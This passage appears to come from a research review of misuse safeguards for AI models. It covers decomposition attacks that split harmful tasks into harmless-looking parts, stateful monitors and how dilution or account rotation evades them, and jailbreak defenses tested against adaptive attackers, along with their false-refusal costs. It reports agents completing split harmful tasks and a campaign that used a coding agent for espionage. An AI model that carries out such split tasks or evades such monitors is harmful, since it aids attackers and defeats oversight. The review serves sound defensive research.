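Anthropic later changed its policy. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may now search for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, and that users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction comes from allowing vulnerability searches, so the figure doesn't show that the classifier got that much better at telling defenders from attackers.

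In biology, the August update mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development."

### Checking who is asking

Professionals who need the blocked answers can apply for verified access. Anthropic runs one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and each relaxes the safeguards only in its own field. In an earlier version, Anthropic staff vetted users by hand, checking whether an organization was legitimate, whether it followed company policy and how well it protected its information. Security matters because anyone who stole an account would gain its privileges. Vetting provides evidence that no prompt contains, but it can't rule out a malicious employee at a respectable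 laboratory.

Verification also raises the share of malicious users among those who remain unverified. Suppose that nine in ten of the legitimate users in the earlier example become verified and none of the malicious ones do. The malicious share of the remaining senders rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a flagged user is malicious rises from 0.2 percent to about 2 percent. This strengthens the case for blocking on the public model, but the burden falls on legitimate users who can't get verified, such as students and independent researchers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, these users also included everyone outside a group of approved US organizations.

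## Harmful tasks split across harmless-looking requests

Verifying users gives a provider information that no prompt can provide. A user's other requests can also be informative, and for some attacks they are the only useful evidence. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, requests them separately and combines the answers. As Glukhov and colleagues argued, a filter can classify every part correctly and still fail to detect the harmful task.

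Attackers already split harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic recognized the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

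### How much splitting helps an attacker

An attacker gains nothing by splitting a task that a freely available model would do anyway. Brown and colleagues, who supplied the earlier comparison of GPT-5 with six other commercial models, therefore assume an attacker with two models: a weak one without safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. They define misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks *T* as

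Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and *r*_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that strong models can answer but refuse to, and that weak models get wrong. They started with the 1,227 rewritten questions that Claude had refused and kept only those that two weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left fifty biology questions. Several capable models had given the same answer to each question, which they took as a sign that it was correct.

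Against GPT-5, splitting the questions gave the attacker correct answers 45.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for the strongest conventional jailbreak. Training the weak model to split questions better raised the rate to 50.6 percent.

Some of those correct answers were guesses. Each question has four options, so guessing is right about 25 percent of the time, and the weak model did little better than that. The uplift from splitting is therefore roughly 20 to 26 points. The jailbreak's uplift is negative by the same measure because refusals count as wrong answers, so the attacker would have scored higher by guessing.

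GPT-5 also refused about half of the parts, so splitting often failed to make them look harmless enough. The better version of the splitting attack beat the strongest jailbreak by 32 points on GPT-5 and 12 points on o3, but trailed it by 7 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

On GPT-5, a defense that perfectly removed adversarial text would cut the jailbreak's success rate from 18.7 percent to 1.3 percent, the rate for direct questions, but the splitting attack would still succeed 45 to 51 percent of the time. As a model gets better at refusing both direct and jailbroken requests, more of the remaining risk comes from requests that contain no adversarial text to remove.

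The uplift also depends on what the attacker already has. When Brown and colleagues gave the attacker Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, the attacker answered 73 percent of the questions both with and without GPT-5's help. A perfect defense around GPT-5 would therefore not have lowered the attacker's score on this test. Harder questions might still show some uplift, but a fixed set of questions becomes less informative as open models improve.

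### Agents and separate sessions

AI agents can carry out the parts of a split task, not only answer questions about them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records, in a simulated set of workplace systems. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 percent of the tasks when given them whole. When the researchers gave them the same tasks in parts and cleared the conversation between parts, these six refused any part of a task only 5.5 to 17 percent of the time. They fully completed 43 to 68 percent of the split tasks, but at most 2.8 percent of the whole ones.

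Three harm classifiers, shown each part alone, labeled about 97 percent of the parts benign. People who checked a sample nearly always agreed, which suggests the classifiers labeled the parts correctly. However, the model that split the tasks also disguised some steps, which may explain part of the high benign rate.

Most failures on split tasks were the agents' mistakes rather than refusals. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these attacks, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer than smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

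In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of separation because they changed only how the parts were delivered. Across nine models and two harmful tasks, the average success rate was 18.7 percent with all the parts in one message, 26 percent with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4 percent with the parts in separate sessions. A model that can see the other parts is evidently more likely to recognize the task. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not much more vulnerable to split tasks.

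### Judging each part alone

Brown and colleagues tested how well a classifier could pick out the parts of harmful questions. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Llama Guard 3 | Jailbreaks | Split questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
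| After training on examples of each attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training the classifier helped with both, but split questions remained harder to detect even though its training examples were made the same way. An attacker who split questions differently would probably be even harder to catch.

The low scores may reflect the labeling rather than a poor classifier. The researchers labeled a part harmful if it came from one of their refused questions, and harmless if it came from an existing dataset of questions that models readily answer. Two parts with nearly identical wording could therefore have opposite labels, and no classifier could tell them apart by wording alone.

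### Keeping a record of each user

The simplest stateful monitor rereads a user's most recent requests, but it fails if the user sends enough harmless requests to push the revealing ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead keep a buffer of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the whole buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system denies that user's later requests.

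With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the buffer raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge must be able to reason about how requests fit together.

When harmful requests are rare, as they usually are, most flags are wrong. The next table shows the share of flags that were correct when the monitor caught 90 percent of harmful cases.

| Harmful share of prompts | Judging single prompts | With the buffer |
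|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer works far better against dilution because harmless requests rarely displace suspicious ones. But more than four in five of its flags were still false positives, a serious problem for a system that responds by cutting users off.

Isak and Dressman keep a record of what users have obtained instead of what they asked for. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model checks the answers against the list and marks the components they supplied. The user's inventory combines the marks from all sessions:

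*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

Suppose an attack has five components. If one session supplies the first and third and another supplies the third and fourth, the user's inventory contains three of the five. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing to the inventory, and components are never removed from it. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of any attack's components.

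On 336 test scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75 percent. A third monitor, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages much as the buffer does, caught 72 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the user's history at all. The inventory had a clearer advantage when the researchers flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message monitor's detection rate fell from 59 to 43 percent, while Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent.

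Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. By design, it also doesn't account for the user's purpose, so a security trainer who builds a realistic phishing exercise for a company's staff could collect the same marks as a criminal.

### Whether a flag is right, and whether it comes in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contain split tasks, and others contain prompt injections, which are harmful instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email. When each monitor could flag at most 10 percent of the harmless transcripts, the best one caught 96 percent of the split tasks.

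If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is harmful, a provider with 100,000 transcripts has 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 96 of them but also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

96 / (96 + 9,990) ≈ 0.0095

or about 1 percent. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.1 percent of harmless transcripts. Current monitors are a long way from that. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2 percent budget on three basic monitors, each tested on both kinds of attack. In five of the six cases, no threshold met the budget, because the monitor, an open model called Gemma 4, had given too many harmless transcripts its highest scores.

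A flag may also come at the wrong time. A flag after a data theft does little good because the data can't be taken back, while a flag on the first message may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong. The researchers therefore marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the overall goal. On split tasks, Gemma's first flag fell inside the window at most half the time. The best result from another model was slightly above half.

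These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they chose the thresholds on separate data, Gemma's timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. Some of these would still be useful in practice. When the researchers also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, five monitors improved by 14 to 27 points. Whether an early flag counts as a mistake therefore depends partly on how much preparation a provider is willing to let an agent finish.

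### Several accounts

In the split-task transcripts, one user sends every part in a single conversation, so a monitor can read them all. A per-user record also captures every part as long as the attacker uses one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate among accounts, although opening new ones takes effort and the rotation may look unusual.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a request scores high enough, or its group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

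With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66 percent of attacks while wrongly interrupting 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55 percent at the same rate of wrongful interruptions. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variants of the same text across accounts.

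Grouping similar requests can't show who receives the answers. Three strangers may each ask for one of the three parts of a harmful program for unrelated reasons, or one person may ask for all three through separate accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if the requests and accounts look the same in both cases, no monitor can tell the two cases apart.

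They also calculate what protection costs when harmless users ask for the same parts and the attacker gets one try at each. To stop a task, a provider has to block at least one necessary part, and it must then block the harmless requests for that part too. Let *D* be the number of harmless requests for the cheapest part to block in each task, added up over all tasks, and let *B* be the number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is

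max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests that matched parts of 91 harmful programming tasks. *D* was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5 percent of the matching requests. A provider that blocked only 1 percent of them, or about 114, could stop about 6 percent of attacks. It would not need to block any requests unrelated to the tasks.

This calculation assumes that harmless users, like the attacker, arrive through new accounts with no history. If regular customers keep recognizable accounts, a provider can treat newcomers more strictly. In the most favorable case Sun and colleagues consider, the provider could stop every single-try attack by blocking about 0.8 percent of the matching harmless requests. A provider can move toward that case by making new accounts harder to open, for example by requiring payment or identity checks.

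None of the practical monitors in their experiments came close to solving the problem. Each was allowed to block up to 1 percent of matching harmless requests and up to 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. On the main test, the best monitor that stayed within both limits still let 97.6 percent of attacks succeed.

### Why synthetic tests may flatter monitors

Providers rarely publish real attacks, so researchers generate most of their test data with language models. A monitor can then score well by detecting traces of how the data was made instead of signs of an attack. Sun and colleagues found this flaw in their own test, where every matched harmless request began with the same 162-character passage and no attack request did. A simple classifier based on word and letter patterns separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.9999). After the researchers deleted the passage, the AUC fell to 0.49,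 no better than guessing.

The choice of harmless traffic can have a similar effect. Isak and Dressman drew some of theirs from a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with phishing or weapons. A monitor could do well on such data by recognizing the subject. In practice, it would also have to distinguish attackers from security staff and students asking about the same subject.

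Another weakness of Pramod and colleagues' transcripts is that Gemma 4 generated all the agents' replies, simulated every tool, and was also one of the main monitors. The researchers partly addressed this by testing monitors from other companies, and got broadly similar results. Synthetic data can also make monitors look worse than they are, because it usually lacks payment details, login patterns and other clues that a provider could use to connect accounts.

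### The privacy cost of keeping histories

To catch a split task, a provider has to keep records on every user, because it doesn't know in advance who is dangerous. A buffer of suspicious requests is particularly sensitive because, for an innocent user, it would tend to collect the questions that are easiest to misread, such as those about overdoses, abuse or extremist groups. A monitor that works across accounts also has to store and compare conversations from many customers.

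Magnet's inventory is less intrusive because a provider could keep the marks and delete the text. But the marks accumulate, so the longer someone uses the service, the more likely they are to reach the threshold by accident.

Identity checks would make histories more useful, but they would end anonymous use and exclude people who lack the right documents or a bank card. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible way to link requests. Such a credential might let a provider confirm that two requests came from the same customer without learning the customer's name.

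False alarms further reduce users' privacy when people review the flagged conversations. Pramod and colleagues, who describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", built transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the models tested, even monitors instructed to judge only the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these transcripts. A provider could limit the exposure by deleting histories after a month, but it would then miss the early parts of any attack that took longer.

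## Attackers who adapt, and costs to ordinary users

Monitors that keep histories reduce ordinary users' privacy somewhat, and defenses that act on a single prompt lead to refused questions, worse answers and longer waits. Whether the protection justifies these drawbacks depends partly on how long it lasts, because attackers notice when a method stops working and try another.

### Six defenses on one test

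Li and colleagues, who built SecurityLingua at Microsoft and the University of Surrey, compared it in 2025 with five other defenses on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which were already old. They used GCG, PAIR, a set of handwritten jailbreaks and an automated random-search attack. One of the defenses, intention analysis, has the target model work out what a prompt is after before answering it. These are the average attack success rates across the three models:

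| Defense | All four attacks | PAIR | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 87% |
| Perplexity filter | 21% | 16% | 68% |
| Intention analysis | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 8% | 20% |
| Trained classifier | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 1% | 14% |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The handwritten jailbreaks, a quarter of the test, never succeeded against the undefended models, so no defense could improve on that quarter. With the trained classifier, they succeeded 2 to 4 percent of the time. A classifier that only blocks prompts can't make a model more compliant, so the measurements must vary by a few points for other reasons. The differences between SmoothLLM, the classifier and erase-and-check are too small to rank them.

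SecurityLingua's lead over SmoothLLM comes almost entirely from the GPT-4 results, where random search succeeded 56 percent of the time against SmoothLLM and 3 percent against SecurityLingua. On the other two models, SmoothLLM did slightly better against random search.

Li and colleagues trained the classifier themselves from RoBERTa, a small language model, so its 6 percent is weak evidence about the much larger classifiers that companies use. Because they give no results for plain harmful requests, we also can't tell whether SecurityLingua's remaining 1 percent comes from packaging that still works or from requests the models would have answered anyway.

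### When the attacker can respond

All four attacks predate SecurityLingua, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would resist an attacker who knows about it. Liu and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of IBProtector in 2024, letting PAIR revise its prompts against each defense for up to 20 rounds, with three versions per round, on 50 requests. The table compares the results with those for fixed PAIR prompts in the same paper. RA-LLM is another defense that randomly alters prompts.

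| Defense | Vicuna, fixed | Vicuna, adaptive | LLaMA-2, fixed | LLaMA-2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 92% | 67.5% | 52% |
| SmoothLLM | 68.3% | 96% | 43.3% | 52% |
| RA-LLM | 34.2% | 90% | 40.0% | 58% |
| SemanticSmooth | 20.0% | 86% | 40.8% | 44% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 52% | 16.7% | 36% |

The two tests used different numbers of prompts, so only large differences between the columns mean much. On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth and IBProtector performed almost equally well against fixed prompts. When the attacker could revise its prompts, SemanticSmooth stopped only three more of the 50 requests than no defense, while IBProtector stopped nearly half. The attack succeeded on two more requests against SmoothLLM (96 percent) than against the undefended model, a difference that could easily be chance.

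IBProtector also raised the average number of rounds on Vicuna from about 6 to 16, but that is still fewer than 50 prompts, which an automated attack can easily send. The 52 percent figure may make IBProtector look more effective than it is, because its training data included PAIR prompts and an attacker could choose a method that wasn't in that data.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that the optimizers of the time struggled to produce suffixes that looked ordinary and still worked, which gave some reason to hope that perplexity filters would last longer. They estimated that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, so even a defense that only makes the search harder has some value. But they warned that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change". In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) reported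 that adaptive attacks had overcome 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests.

An attacker can also avoid a perplexity filter by writing fluent text. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter in front of Llama-3-8B with nine attacks, and it let through 96 percent of the attack prompts. It even let through 62 percent of the GCG prompts, although the filter in Jain and colleagues' tests had stopped almost all GCG prompts. Both teams set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request on a list, but they used different lists, and one very oddly worded request can raise the threshold enough to let many nonsense strings through.

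Some of the nine attacks adapt their prompts to the system they target. LLM-Fuzzer does this with single prompts, and X-Teaming does it over a whole conversation. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are harm classifiers, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows the versions that check prompts.

| Defense | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
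| None | 49% | 91% | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 48% | 96% | 23.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 50% | 85% | 30.3% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 96% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 1% | 92% | 13.5% |

The classifiers, which judge content, stopped the adaptive attack LLM-Fuzzer almost completely, while the two content-agnostic defenses had no visible effect on it. No defense in the table helped much against X-Teaming, another adaptive attack, and classifiers that also read the model's answers did no better.

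SmoothLLM's high average attack success rate comes from a single multi-turn attack, which succeeded 23 percent of the time without the defense and 89 percent with it. Across the other eight attacks, the average success rate was 23.0 percent with SmoothLLM and 23.8 percent without it.

### What ordinary users pay

Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters flagged 6 percent of ordinary instructions when they checked whole prompts and 9 percent when they checked short stretches. Individual results ranged from about 2 to 16 percent, depending on which model measured the perplexity. Li and colleagues later measured how several defenses affected GPT-4 on four academic tests:

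| Defense | Average score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 69.5 | 8.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 58.0 | 4.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 69.3 | 3.8% |
| Trained classifier | 68.6 | 2.1% |
| Intention analysis | 71.1 | 0% |
| SecurityLingua | 72.0 | 0% |

The accuracy scores apparently leave out refused questions, so the perplexity filter seems to lower accuracy hardly at all. On one science test, the filter refused 5.7 percent of questions, so GPT-4 could have answered at most 94.3 percent correctly, yet its score was 96.1. If we count refusals as wrong answers, the filter's average falls to about 64 and SmoothLLM's to about 55. The filter also refused 18.6 percent of a set of harmless school mathematics problems.

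SmoothLLM added about 4,260 tokens per query because it ran ten copies of each prompt. Erase-and-check added about 9,000, and SecurityLingua added 32. SmoothLLM also added two seconds of delay when it ran the copies one after another, or half a second when it ran them in parallel. SecurityLingua added 25 milliseconds.

SecurityLingua's perfect record on refusals in the four academic tests is weak evidence that it avoids false refusals, because models rarely refuse exam questions. It is most likely to cause problems for users whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, because a blunt statement of their apparent intention might make the model refuse. The tests were not designed to measure that.

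In Jain and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Part of the loss occurred because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

These costs have not gone away with newer models. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the quality of the answers and the total response time of an AI agent:

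| Model and defense | Harmless prompts refused | Quality score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, none | 2.4% | 76 | 72 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, paraphrase | 18.8% | 48 | 131 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 60 | 825 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 8.0% | 76 | 14 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | 33.2% | 47 | 41 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 67 | 59 s |

Both defenses also made Qwen comply with plain harmful requests more often, as they had with Llama. Its compliance rate rose from 3.7 percent to 10.4 percent with paraphrasing and to 11.5 percent with SmoothLLM. Because the increase appeared in both models, it is less likely to be due to chance.

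Against nine jailbreaks on Llama, paraphrasing cut the average success rate from 34 percent to 0.7 percent, while SmoothLLM cut it only to 20 percent. With paraphrasing, however, a third of the harmless prompts also failed. Some of the attacks probably failed for the same reason, either because the rewording lost what the user had asked for or because the system refused indiscriminately.

Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and efficiency into one score, and using no defense ranked among the top three options for both models. However, they measured security on plain harmful requests, which have no packaging to remove, and not on the attacks these defenses were designed to stop.

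### A fair test

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, define a defense's success rate as

*ν* = (*α* − *α*_d) / *α*

where *α* is the attack success rate without the defense and *α*_d is the rate with it. By this measure, Jain and colleagues' paraphraser scores 94 percent on Vicuna and 66 percent on Guanaco, although it removed the suffixes about equally well on both. Xu and colleagues also warn that a defense can score well by producing safe but uninformative answers.

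A better test would have four arms: plain harmful requests, the same requests in packaging, dual-use requests, and ordinary requests. Researchers would run each arm with and without the defense, on one model that refuses reliably and one that seldom refuses.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Packaged against plain, no defense | How much the packaging helps, and so the most that perfect removal could gain |
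| Packaged against plain, with the defense | How much of that help survives |
| Plain, with and without the defense | Whether the defense blocks harmful requests itself or weakens the model's refusals |
| Dual-use, with and without the defense | How much help legitimate professionals lose, including through deleted context |
| Ordinary, with and without the defense | False refusals, lower quality and delay |
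| Strongly against weakly refusing model | How much the protection depends on the model's own refusals |

These invented results show why every arm matters. The first four columns give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of requests that the strongly refusing model answers usefully.

| System | Strong, plain | Strong, packaged | Weak, plain | Weak, packaged | Dual-use | Ordinary |
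|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Perfect removal | 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Classifier that catches 90% | 0.2% | 5% | 8% | 9% | 75% | 97% |
| Heavy scrambling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |

If researchers tested only packaged requests on the strong model, scrambling would rank first, removal second and the classifier last. Tests on the weak model show that removal depends on refusals, and tests with ordinary requests show that scrambling works by making prompts unreadable. Tests with dual-use requests show the classifier's main drawback.

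The plain and packaged arms also need the same number of tries. If only the packaged arm had extra tries, the measured effect of packaging would include the effect of those tries. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna and found that at least one try succeeded for 58 percent of requests with five tries and 98 percent with 80. None of the four attacks written by language models did better than plain requests on Vicuna when each had 80 tries. But on Llama 2, the best of them succeeded on 81 percent of requests, compared with 9 percent for plain ones.

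In the packaged arm, the attacker should be able to revise prompts against each defense separately, with the same budget for each. The ordinary arm should include harmless prompts with unusual forms, such as fiction, code and text full of spelling mistakes, because a form-based defense is most likely to hurt the users who write them.

Jain and colleagues' 2023 experiment on retokenization comes close to this design because it also measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests, but it had no dual-use arm. Mia and colleagues used two newer models, but both refuse most plain harmful requests, and the plain and packaged requests came from different collections.

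### A cheap layer before a classifier

A perplexity filter that is a poor defense alone can still catch attacks that a classifier misses. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with five attacks, the filter alone reduced attack success by 19.2 percent on average and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 8.9 percent. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier from Meta, reduced attack success by 54 percent and lowered quality by only 0.8 percent. A defense also called Prompt Guard refused every benign prompt in Mia and colleagues' tests, so the results evidently depend heavily on the setup.

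Luo and Han then added the filter to combinations of classifiers:

| Classifiers | Attack reduction without filter | With filter | Further loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard and a 20-billion-parameter guard model | 82.3% | 87.2% | 2.6 points |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard | 86.7% | 90.2% | 2.5 points |
| All three | 94.2% | 95.4% | 1.6 points |

The gains from adding the filter look small because the classifiers had already stopped most attacks. The filter stopped 21 to 28 percent of the remaining attacks, a slightly larger share than it stopped alone, so it was catching different attacks from the classifiers. But it also reduced quality too much, and Luo and Han leave it out of every combination they recommend.

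One system that Luo and Han recommend uses two classifiers on prompts and two on answers. It reduced attack success by 94.6 percent and added about half a second of delay. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it reduced attack success by 92 and 96 percent, but it refused 7 to 8 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Without it, neither model refused any of those prompts. Luo and Han chose the attacks because they worked against undefended models, so these figures don't measure how well an attacker could do by targeting this system.

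The number of ordinary prompts the perplexity filter flags depends on its threshold. A 6 percent rate means 60,000 flagged in a million. At the 0.04 percent that NVIDIA reported for its check on the beginnings and ends of prompts, the number is 400. A provider that wants only to stop obvious nonsense can set a lenient threshold and leave everything else to the classifier.

How much a filter harms ordinary users also depends on what happens to the prompts it flags. Jain and colleagues suggest passing them to other defenses instead of discarding them. Suppose the filter flags 6 percent of ordinary prompts and a second, stricter classifier wrongly blocks 2 percent of those. Only 0.12 percent of ordinary prompts would then be blocked. Mia and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI agents, with light monitoring throughout and stronger checks before risky actions.

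The main classifier still has to check the prompts that the filter doesn't flag. Fluent jailbreaks and plain harmful requests have low perplexity, so letting low-perplexity prompts skip the classifier would exempt the attacks that most need checking. Anthropic can use its linear probe to decide which conversations get a full check because the probe responds to harmful content.

A filter for nonsense may also protect the harm classifier. Most harm classifiers are language models, so an attacker can try to confuse them with optimized strings, as with the model they guard. If the filter removes those strings, the attacker has to use readable text, which is closer to the classifier's training data.

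A provider could also use SecurityLingua to help a classifier by giving the classifier both the original prompt and the extracted request. A question buried in a long story would then also appear in plain words. Erase-and-check has the same aim but takes far more computation. Li and colleagues gave SecurityLingua's extract only to the target model, so how much it would help a classifier is still unknown.
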